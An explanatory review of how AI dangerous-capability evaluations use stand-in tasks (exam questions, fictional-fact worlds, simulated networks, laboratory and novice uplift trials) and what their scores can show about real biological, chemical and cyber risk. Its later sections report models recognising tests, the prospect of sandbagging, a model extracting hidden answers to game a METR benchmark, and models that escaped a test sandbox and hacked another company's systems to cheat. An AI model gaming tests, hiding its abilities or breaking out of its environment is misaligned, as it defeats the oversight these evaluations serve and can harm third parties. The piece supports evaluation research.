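# Can tests on invented scenarios show that AI makes real-world harm more likely?

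## Why are dangerous abilities tested on invented tasks?

AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers test language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to find out how much the models could help someone cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a new model needs, and policymakers use them as evidence about danger. Nearly all the tests replace the harmful act with an invented scenario, such as an exam question, a set of fictional facts, a computer network with no real users, or a laboratory exercise with a harmless organism. In it, the model or a person using it carries out a stand-in task, often called a "proxy task" in the literature. The evaluators then treat the outcome as evidence about the target task, the real harmful one.

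Researchers cannot measure dangerous abilities by having people attempt the real task and counting how many succeed. Making a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere, and so is breaking into a network without its owner's permission. Volunteers' consent would not be enough to make such a test ethical, since a pathogen can infect people who never consented. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers have to rely on safe approximations, but concede that performance on an approximation does not always predict what people do in real settings.

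Even a written test can be dangerous, because a full set of questions about making a weapon, with correct answers, would be close to a manual. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give this in *The WMDP Benchmark* as their reason for not writing one. Evaluators could keep such a test secret, but then outsiders could not check it. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a newsletter post from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, treats this as a trade-off that private sharing with auditors eases only a little. The remaining option is to wait for actual attacks. SecureBio ranks incidents above every experiment as evidence, but expects that even then investigators would struggle to prove that an attack would have failed without AI.

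### Capability, uplift, hazard and risk

Suppose an AI assistant can look at photographs of a lock and advise its user on how to pick it. The assistant's capability is what it can do when users get the best out of it, with clear photographs and good questions. Its uplift is how much better people pick locks with it than with the tools they would otherwise have, in this case web videos and forums. Experiments on hazardous tasks use the same comparison. For example, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet.

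Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

Suppose 10 of 100 beginners open a practice lock within an hour using only the web, and 20 of another 100 do so using the web and the assistant. Then U, the second success rate divided by the first, is 2. A value of 1 would mean no gain.

The ratio U is easy to interpret, but it has two awkward properties. First, if nobody succeeds without AI, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a wholly new ability, which deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small study it may just be luck, since ten people who each have a one-in-ten chance of success will all fail about 35% of the time. Second, when the score is a percentage, U cannot exceed 1 divided by the unaided score. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI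 labs actually measure the risk*, noticed this limit in Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4. The document set a threshold of five times an internet-only baseline of 25%, which would require a score of 125% unless the scale runs past 100, and it did not give the scale.

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a lock that strangers can pick. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its size, and the change in risk can be very different from the uplift. A town might have 100 burglaries a year, two of which involve a picked lock. If the assistant doubles the success of burglars who pick locks, and nothing else changes, the town has 102 burglaries. The uplift ratio is 2, but the number of burglaries rises by 2%. The rise would be larger if the assistant also led new people to attempt burglary, which no experiment with practice locks could detect.

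### Exam questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and very common. In June 2025, Ho and Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed developers' published tests for biological risk. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

One of the three public question sets they encountered most often was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues. The first version had 4,157 four-option questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. *ICCU* (2026) describes a smaller version, with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

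Its design shows how stand-in questions can stay close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. Academics and consultants first wrote threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to pass through. For biology, these run from the idea for an attack, through designing, building and testing an agent, to releasing it. For cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to what an intruder does once inside. The team then wrote questions on precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, published research on enhanced pathogens is a precursor to developing new viruses, and a question can cover just one of a cyberweapon's several components.

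Domain experts flagged questions that looked sensitive, and the team dropped them at once. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check the release against US export-control rules.

The vetting removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to check the public ones. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, each scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. The scores still matched after the team applied "unlearning", a training method that removes chosen knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues conclude that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. That seems fair as a claim about knowledge, at least for those two models. But both sets consist of multiple-choice biology questions, so the matching scores don't show whether a high-scoring model could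 guide anyone through a procedure.

Unlearning was the second purpose of the WMDP benchmark. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while the score on a broad academic exam fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Ho and Berg suspect that this purpose explains why many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. They also found the benchmark largely saturated by mid-2025, with leading models scoring so near the top that it barely distinguished them.

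Developers still use it. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses its biology and chemistry parts to measure recall of hazardous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the chemistry part but notes that the questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or apply its knowledge in a multi-step task. Exam questions therefore cover the subject matter of the target task but test almost nothing a person would have to do with it.

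### Made-up facts

Tests built on wholly fictional facts instead keep the reasoning and drop the subject matter. Their main advantage is that a model cannot answer from memory. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, so a correct answer to a question about the real world may only be recall.

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters, using non-hazardous general knowledge. They took about 161,000 linked facts from a public database and wrote two matching collections of documents. One kept the real names, and the other changed every person, place and date consistently. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. Each of the 1,200 test questions had a version for each collection and required the model to combine several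 facts. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the questions with real names and close to zero on those with invented names. When given the relevant documents mixed with some irrelevant ones, the models did as well on the invented names as on the real ones, or slightly better.

The method therefore does block recall. But a real attacker can benefit from what the model remembers about the real world, so a test on fictional facts could understate what the same model would do with real ones. In a second task, where models had to get from one page to another by following links, they scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher with real names.

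The comparison also works only if the two versions are equally hard. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier studies for comparing a fictional collection with a quite different factual one, because a gap in scores might then come from difficulty rather than memory. To avoid this, it generates both versions from the same templates.

Harmless puzzles can bear directly on a safety question. Some developers hope to make models safer by removing dangerous knowledge from the training text, but hints of it may survive, scattered over many documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could piece such hints together. In one of its five tasks, a model trained on distances between an unnamed city and known cities could then state that the city was Paris and use that fact to answer other questions. This shows one way a model might recover censored knowledge, but not whether it could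 reassemble something as long and intricate as a weapons procedure.

### Plans, networks and laboratories

Tests of written attack planning involve human participants, which exam questions and fictional documents do not need. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. A trial like this reproduces the order of the steps and the back-and-forth between a person and a model. Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because writing a plan does not test practical skill, access to materials or an attacker's persistence.

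Evaluators usually test cyber attack abilities with a simulated network, a group of computers they set up with deliberate weaknesses so that a model can attack them without breaking into anyone's real systems. The model has to issue working commands to running software, which exam questions never require. In a small illustration of the difference, Amazon's evaluators found that Nova Premier had more theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity than their comparison model, but saw no change in its ability to complete practical hacking exercises.

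Laboratory work on harmless organisms comes closest to the physical side of the target task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "knowledge-based uplift", which someone can demonstrate in writing, from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. It gave novices five tasks that together model the making of a virus, with a gene-delivery virus in place of a pathogen. Participants handled real cells and equipment, but they did not have to find a laboratory or hide their work.

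Cost strongly influences which of these stand-ins evaluators choose. SecureBio estimates that developing a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions. Developers may also have released a newer model by the time a trial finishes.

### Five steps from a score to a risk

Whichever stand-in the evaluators pick, the score alone can't support a claim about risk. The claim also depends on a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

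1. **From score to capability.** The test has to measure the ability that it claims to measure, which researchers call construct validity. The evaluators also have to show that they got the model's best performance out of it, through prompts, tools, training or practice. That work is elicitation, and because it is seldom complete, SecureBio regards scores as typically lower bounds. Leaked answers push the other way, so evaluators need evidence that the model had not seen the questions in training.

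2. **From capability to help for a person.** A model may know things that a novice cannot get out of it or cannot apply. The evidence here comes from experiments with people, preferably randomised controlled trials, which assign participants by chance to have AI or not. Vaccaro and colleagues want a further condition in which the AI does the task alone, so that researchers can tell whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

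3. **From help on the stand-in to help on the target task.** *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluations rest on the assumption that the measured tasks represent the real ones well. Support for it would come from studies in which results on one task predict results on other, related tasks. This is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those in the test.

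4. **From help to more successful attacks.** Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, list what matters besides the AI: who the users are, what they know and intend, which materials and tools they can reach, and which safeguards stand in their way. A lone attacker, an organised group and an insider at a laboratory would each gain something different. The relevant evidence is about attackers, from case histories, incident records and intelligence, and governments hold much of it.

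5. **From attacks to expected harm.** Two successful attacks can differ enormously in their damage. This inference needs estimates of how often attacks of each size would happen and what each would cost in lives or money, with records of past outbreaks and intrusions to check them against.

Stand-in tests differ in how much of this chain must be inferred. With an exam score, all of it must be. A randomised trial directly measures how much the AI helps a person, though only on the stand-in task, and a laboratory trial also makes that task more like the physical work of the target task. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing uplift figures across written tests, computer-based work and laboratory trials. They recommend measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately.

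## What does a result on an invented task show by itself?

Someone who cites an invented scenario as evidence that AI can help people do harm may be making any of three claims. The claim may be that a mechanism exists, meaning that a model can do a certain kind of thing at all. It may be about the size of the effect in the test, such as success on 62% of the items, or about the size of the effect in the world, among people with real aims and obstacles. A well-run test can settle whether the mechanism exists, at least for the models tested, and it directly measures the effect in the test. Estimating the effect in the world, which is usually what policymakers want to know, requires other evidence.

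### Mechanism and magnitude in a constructed example

This example is invented, including its figures. Evaluators write 200 small fictional worlds to test whether an assistant can combine harmless pieces of information into a dangerous conclusion. In one world, according to a geology note, a mineral called tavrite gives off a vapour called brell when warm. According to a travel guide, people who breathe brell sleep for a day. The assistant reads both documents and has to say what could go wrong in a room full of tavrite. The dangerous conclusion, which neither document states, is that heating the room would knock out everyone inside.

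As a control, the evaluators rerun every world with one necessary document swapped for an irrelevant one. The assistant reaches the dangerous conclusion in 124 of the 200 complete worlds (62%) and in 6 of the 200 incomplete ones (3%). It cannot remember tavrite from its training, and the two runs differ only in the swapped document, so the gap of 59 percentage points must come from combining documents. This proves that this assistant combines documents in these worlds, and a much smaller gap would have proved it too, as long as it was too large to be chance.

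The 62% is weaker evidence because it depends on the mix of worlds the designers chose. The assistant succeeds 90% of the time when the conclusion follows from two documents and 34% of the time when it needs four, and half of the worlds are of each kind. If the designers had written 180 two-document worlds and 20 four-document worlds, the same assistant would have scored 84%. With the opposite mix, it would have scored 40%. No mix is correct, because the designers would need to draw a fair sample from a list of the real dangerous conclusions that harmless sources imply, and nobody has such a list.

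Error bars don't fix this. With 200 worlds, the 62% has a margin of about 7 points either way, which covers the chance variation from writing another 200 worlds to the same recipe but not the choice of recipe. Many benchmark papers leave out even that margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, reports that Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles on benchmarks and found that just 16% backed their comparisons with an estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test.

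The result is even weaker evidence about real-world effects. The evaluators gave the assistant the right documents, whereas a real user would have to find them among thousands without knowing which ones mattered. The conclusion might also already be in a textbook, in which case the uplift ratio would be close to 1 however well the assistant scored.

### Published tests built on fictional facts

The published task most similar to this example is the hidden-city task in *Connecting the Dots*, where the distances represented the surviving hints of a censored fact. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of distance and direction, covering five hidden cities. The models named the correct city 56% of the time on average when asked directly.

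This shows that a model can infer a city's identity from training statements that don't individually reveal it. The 56% was measured on Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and would probably have been lower for five provincial towns. The researchers chose their tasks to demonstrate the ability, and they judged the models of 2024 unlikely to show it in safety-relevant contexts, which would require much more complex inferences. The finding that such inference is possible still stands, but their judgement is too old to apply to current models.

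In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) show that a failure on fictional facts can be misleading. They tested whether models can combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, because people who monitor AI systems hope to catch harmful plans in the written reasoning. They gave four models extra training on facts about invented couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, using couples for whom the models had learned only the separate facts. The models recalled the single facts and combined them well when allowed to reason in writing, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

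The models' failure to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents does not by itself show a basic limit. They succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt, and they could also succeed when one of the facts was real. For example, a model that had learned that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against spurious successes, which come from memory and shortcuts, and spurious failures, which come from artificial set-ups unlike the way developers train models. Using invented facts prevents these spurious successes but can cause spurious failures.

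The mechanisms these tests demonstrate are also specific to particular models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about fictitious chatbots to work out which of them had produced a sample of text, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of doing this. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), a small open model was given all the facts about some fictional entities. It answered every component question correctly but still gave wrong answers to questions that combined them.

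Combining facts in a made-up world seems to draw on an ability that models also use with real facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on simple, rule-generated fictional worlds improved models' scores on every real-world multi-step question set tested. But this is evidence about training, and we can't use it to convert a score on fictional items into a score on real ones.

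When every document in an invented test is true by stipulation, the test rewards models for trusting what they read. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, replaced the treatments in real medical trial reports with nonsense words or toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly took the altered evidence at face value and gave confident answers. Real sources contain errors, and a model that accepts them uncritically could mislead a would-be attacker as easily as help one.

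### What high and low scores are worth

Evaluators often want to use a test to judge whether a model is dangerous. Rule-in evidence greatly raises the probability that it is, and rule-out evidence greatly lowers it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why the same test can be good at providing one kind of evidence and poor at providing the other.

Suppose evaluators think, before testing, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. On their test, 95% of dangerous models score high, but so do 70% of harmless ones, as could easily happen with an exam on textbook biology. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 19 of those score high. Of the 80 harmless models, 56 score high. A high score therefore puts a model in a group of 75, of which 19 are dangerous:

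$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.80} \approx 25\%$$

A high score would make an alarming headline, but it raises the evaluators' estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 25%. Of the 25 models with low scores, 1 is dangerous, so a low score reduces the estimate to 4%.

The table adds two variations, with the same prior of 20%. All the detection rates are illustrative.

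| Test | Dangerous models that score high | Harmless models that score high | Probability of danger after a high score | Probability of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exam, good elicitation | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| Easy exam, weak elicitation | 75% | 70% | 21% | 17% |
| Demanding practical task | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

If weak elicitation causes a quarter of the dangerous models to score low, a low score leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at 17%, hardly below where it started. The easy exam then no longer helps rule danger out, which was its only use. Few harmless models pass a demanding practical task, so a pass is strong evidence of danger, but many dangerous models fail it too, so a failure does little to rule danger out.

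By the same arithmetic, a high score becomes less informative as a test saturates. As models improve, more of the harmless ones reach the top of an old exam. Once all of them do, a high score leaves the probability at 20%. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

Nobody has measured the 95% or the 70% for real tests, which is the main weakness of the calculation. Measuring them would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and a definition of "dangerous" to sort them by. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists what designers must specify before they can interpret a result: the users, the information those users would have anyway, the range of attacks, the scoring,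 and the rule for deciding that an effect is large enough to matter. The detection rates change with these choices, because a model could be dangerous when used by a trained biologist but useless to a novice. Checking tests against trials with people, which a later section covers, is the most promising way to estimate these rates.

### Why a dangerous model may score low

Tests most commonly underestimate what a model can do because of weak elicitation, which means the evaluator hasn't drawn out the model's full abilities. An evaluator with a deadline tries a few prompts and tools, while a determined user may spend months and train the model further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating worst-case risks. The remedies it lists include testing versions of a model that developers have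 not trained to refuse requests, giving models tools, and making small changes to their weights.

Another reason is that a model may recognise the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which transcripts were tests, using a collection of 413 evaluation sessions and 333 sessions of ordinary use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

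Models also bring up the possibility that they are being evaluated without being asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, which found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of such statements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

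If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found in each a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation, with a score above 0.7 on a 0.5-to-1 scale. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the evaluator couldn't trust the results.

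A model's awareness that it is being tested probably matters less for tests of dangerous ability than for tests of behaviour. If a model behaves well only when observed, a test of its behaviour is misleading. A test of ability can still be fair when the model knows about it, unless the model deliberately performs below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The evidence that awareness changes behaviour at all is mixed. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered awareness-related signals inside a model and its safety-relevant behaviour changed. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened such a signal, the change they measured was in how much the models talked about being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also concede that it is untested whether models answer honestly when asked to identify a test.

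Their study also contains an example of ordinary weak elicitation. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Changing only the questions, so that each model got the ones that worked best for it, raised the measured awareness by up to 0.08. That is more than half the gap between the weakest and strongest of the 12 models.

### Why a harmless model may score high

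Leaked answers are the classic cause of inflated scores. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which fairly small amounts of test material in the training text raised scores, even when the questions were reworded. To prevent this, evaluators regularly replace questions or keep the test on a private server. Invented facts protect against leakage only until evaluators publish them, since a later model may train on them. They are also useful for studying leakage. Because a model can't have learned them elsewhere, researchers can add known amounts of fictional material to its training and measure how much its scores rise.

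Faulty questions let a model score well without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Multiple-choice questions are prone to this because the wrong options often reveal the right one. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) addresses this in the biology part of WMDP, the set of exam questions on hazardous knowledge described earlier. It selects 1,076 of those questions for a version that never shows the model the four options together, and instead calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. This makes the test harder and a high score more informative.

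Scoring can go wrong too, especially when another language model does the marking. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. They measured what the models knew, how well they resisted pressure to misbehave, and how usable their answers were when they gave in. Three human experts agreed closely with one another on a sample of the results. The automatic marker ranked the responses in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm, on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the marker "to rank models, not to measure absolute risk". A marker with a steady bias can still support the claim that one model gave more usable answers than another, but any absolute threshold on the same scale would be very inaccurate.

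A model can also game a test, raising its score by some route other than doing the task. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated cheating. In some runs the model had extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

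METR did not call any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this conclusion mostly on evidence other than the test, namely the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

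When a model cheats on a test, the cheating can be better evidence of danger than the score. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes such a case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their score on that test means little, but the break-in showed that they could hack real systems, which is the ability the test was meant to measure.

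SecureBio notes that if a high score triggers costly safeguards, a company would have a motive to suppress its model's performance on the dangerous-capability test, and could do so while the underlying ability kept growing. The lower score would then give false reassurance.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio explains why such tests are still worth running by placing them in a four-tier hierarchy of evidence. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the obstacles that defeated past weapons programmes. These arguments brought many people into the field and justified the first spending on tests, but they rarely convince sceptics. The second tier is evaluations, which range from exam questions to complex tasks in a simulated research environment. The third is uplift trials in real laboratories, and the highest is actual incidents and near-misses.

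SecureBio doesn't give demonstrations, such as a single striking transcript, their own tier of evidence. It grants that a demonstration can prove that a capability exists, but otherwise treats demonstrations as a way to present stronger evidence. A transcript can show that a mechanism exists, but not how large its effect is.

Defenders of evaluations mostly point to their low cost and speed. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what building it did, and the results can be compared across models. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which sit between reasoning about how a drug should work and trials on patients. It argues that people who dismiss evaluations wholesale are demanding better evidence than the field's budgets and release schedules allow.

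It also defends them as rule-out evidence, but a low score is a better reason to worry less about a model than to remove its safeguards. A model that does badly despite proper elicitation, and clearly lacks some necessary knowledge, is less likely to be dangerous. In the example above, its probability of being dangerous is 4%. But SecureBio itself stresses that missing a dangerous model does far more harm than raising a false alarm. At 4%, skipping the safeguards makes sense only if a miss would do less than 24 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards. With weak elicitation and a 17% probability, the limit falls to about 5 times. A miss that contributed to an epidemic would do far more harm than either limit allows.

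SecureBio concedes seven limits. Five of them (gaming, weak elicitation, leakage, saturation and doubtful construct validity) correspond to errors described above, and a sixth is the trade-off between secrecy and outside checking. The remaining limit is that usefulness can jump even though benchmark scores tend to rise smoothly. For example, people quickly took up coding agents once they became good enough for many real tasks. It may be impossible to say in advance which score in biology would mark such a jump, which undermines the common assumption that ten more points on a test mean a little more risk.

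Its suggestion that many good evaluations together can reveal even subtle differences between models also depends on how independent the tests' errors are. If ten tests like the easy exam made their errors independently, ten high scores would raise the probability of danger from 20% to about 84%. But real tests share errors. If all ten reward the same textbook knowledge, the harmless models that pass one will pass them all, and the probability stays near 25%. One exam combined with a different kind of test is therefore much more informative than ten similar exams.

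Trials with people provide a different kind of evidence, which is the main reason to fund them. They can still miss a real effect, for instance if there are too few participants, the task is too hard, or the comparison group uses AI without the researchers' knowledge. SecureBio warns that readers may then conclude that there is no risk, when they should conclude that the trial's design can't detect it.

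## Do people with AI do better at hazardous tasks on a screen?

People with AI mostly do better at these tasks. Two trials from 2024 showed no clear benefit, but in several trials since 2025, people with AI have scored two to five times as high as people with only the web. How worrying those gains are depends on who took part, what the comparison group could use, and whether a higher score would mean more successful attacks.

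### How to build an uplift study

An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who have only ordinary tools, such as search engines and documentation. If the second group lacked those tools, the measured effect of AI would include the benefit of facts that anyone can look up.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want the AI to attempt the task alone, and they use its score to define a second ratio alongside U, called synergy:

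$$S = \frac{\text{people with AI}}{\max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})}$$

If S is below 1, one of the two would have done better without the other.

Comparing people who have AI with a group that has only the web measures the effect of having AI at all. But would-be attackers can already use older models. To measure the effect of releasing a new one, a developer would also need a comparison group with the best model already available.

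Missing a real effect is worse here than raising a false alarm, although most behavioural studies guard mainly against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore also advise researchers to choose the smallest effect that would matter for safety (their example is a U of 5 or more) and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it, known as 95% power.

The number of people needed depends on the success rates as well as on U. The table gives that number for two invented cases, calculated with the standard formula for comparing two proportions and a 5% false-alarm rate.

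| Success without AI | Success with AI | U | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 400 | about 30 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 | 4 | nearly 5,000 |

U is 5 in both rows, but the first AI adds a hundred times as many successes as the second. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell these cases apart. The second AI's four extra successes could still be terrible if each one started an epidemic, but no affordable study would detect the effect. To judge that effect, a policymaker would need both success rates and the number of people likely to try.

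A study that is too small will often find "no significant difference" even when AI helps a great deal. With ten people in each group, researchers would miss a rise in success from 10% to 50% more than half the time. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. In this test, researchers state in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. If that limit is a U of 2, an estimate of 1.2 with a margin of error from 0.8 to 1.8 passes. The same estimate with a margin from 0.4 to 3.6 fails, although neither result differs significantly from 1. The choice of limit matters a lot, because with a limit of 5, an AI that raised success from 10% to 40% could count as harmless.

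### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The most detailed evidence on novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between web-only and AI-assisted work. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single computer-based task.

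The tasks came from eight benchmark suites. Four consisted of multiple-choice questions on virology, human pathogens, molecular biology and general biology research, with up to 90 minutes per question. Two had short-answer questions, with limits of four hours for Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general exam, and six hours for World Class Biology. The other two were a set of three coding tasks, with five hours for each, and a multi-part virology design exercise that could take 13 hours.

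Participants with AI could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study probably understates how much current models would help. The web-only group had to avoid the AI summaries that search engines now display. The researchers could not rule out secret AI use, but most of the people answering written questions were in-person staff on hourly pay, who gained nothing by cheating.

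Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with only the web to just over 17% with AI. The odds therefore rose roughly fourfold, from 5/95 to about 17/83, while U, the ratio of the two accuracies, is only about 3.4. If the web-only accuracy was exactly 5%, the published interval corresponds to a U between about 2.4 and 5.3, which is still a large effect.

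Results differed widely between tasks. The table shows four of them.

| Task | Web only | With AI | U | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long-form virology design | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

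The virology test has the highest U in the table but the smallest of the three gains. Its U also depends on very few correct answers. The test had 60 questions, with about two participants for each, so the web-only score of 5.1% corresponds to around three correct answers. Two more correct web-only answers would have reduced U from 5.4 to about 3.3.

AI helped on every suite except the long design exercise. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, which left little for the AI to find. If so, much of the uplift on the other suites may come from finding and digesting sources. They also left a required instruction out of the participants' version of the exercise, so the result should be interpreted cautiously.

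The study's main weakness is that all the written results come from the same ten people. They answered about 200 different questions, but another ten people might have used the AI much better or worse.

#### Comparison with experts and with AI alone

Four test suites had scores from experts who worked without AI, and novices with AI beat them on three. On the virology test, for example, the experts scored 22.2% and the novices 27.7%. On molecular biology, the experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90. The comparison therefore shows only that novices with AI can match experts on these questions when the novices have more time.

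AI alone often beat the novices who were using it. It scored 49.2% on molecular biology, almost twice the score of novices with AI, and 60.5% on general biology research, where novices with AI scored 42.2%. The synergy ratio S is therefore about 0.5 for molecular biology and 0.7 for general biology research. On average, these participants would have scored higher by submitting a model's answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. Measured uplift therefore depends on users' skill with AI as well as on the model, and could rise as people learn to use the same model better.

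Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped that part of the study early.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting hazardous information out of the models, but this finding is weaker than it looks. The figure is the share whose written notes contained no sign of such difficulty, according to an automatic classifier. The classifier evidently made many mistakes, since it found AI refusals in the notes of 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those in the web-only condition, who had no AI.

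### Planning attacks on paper, 2024 and 2025

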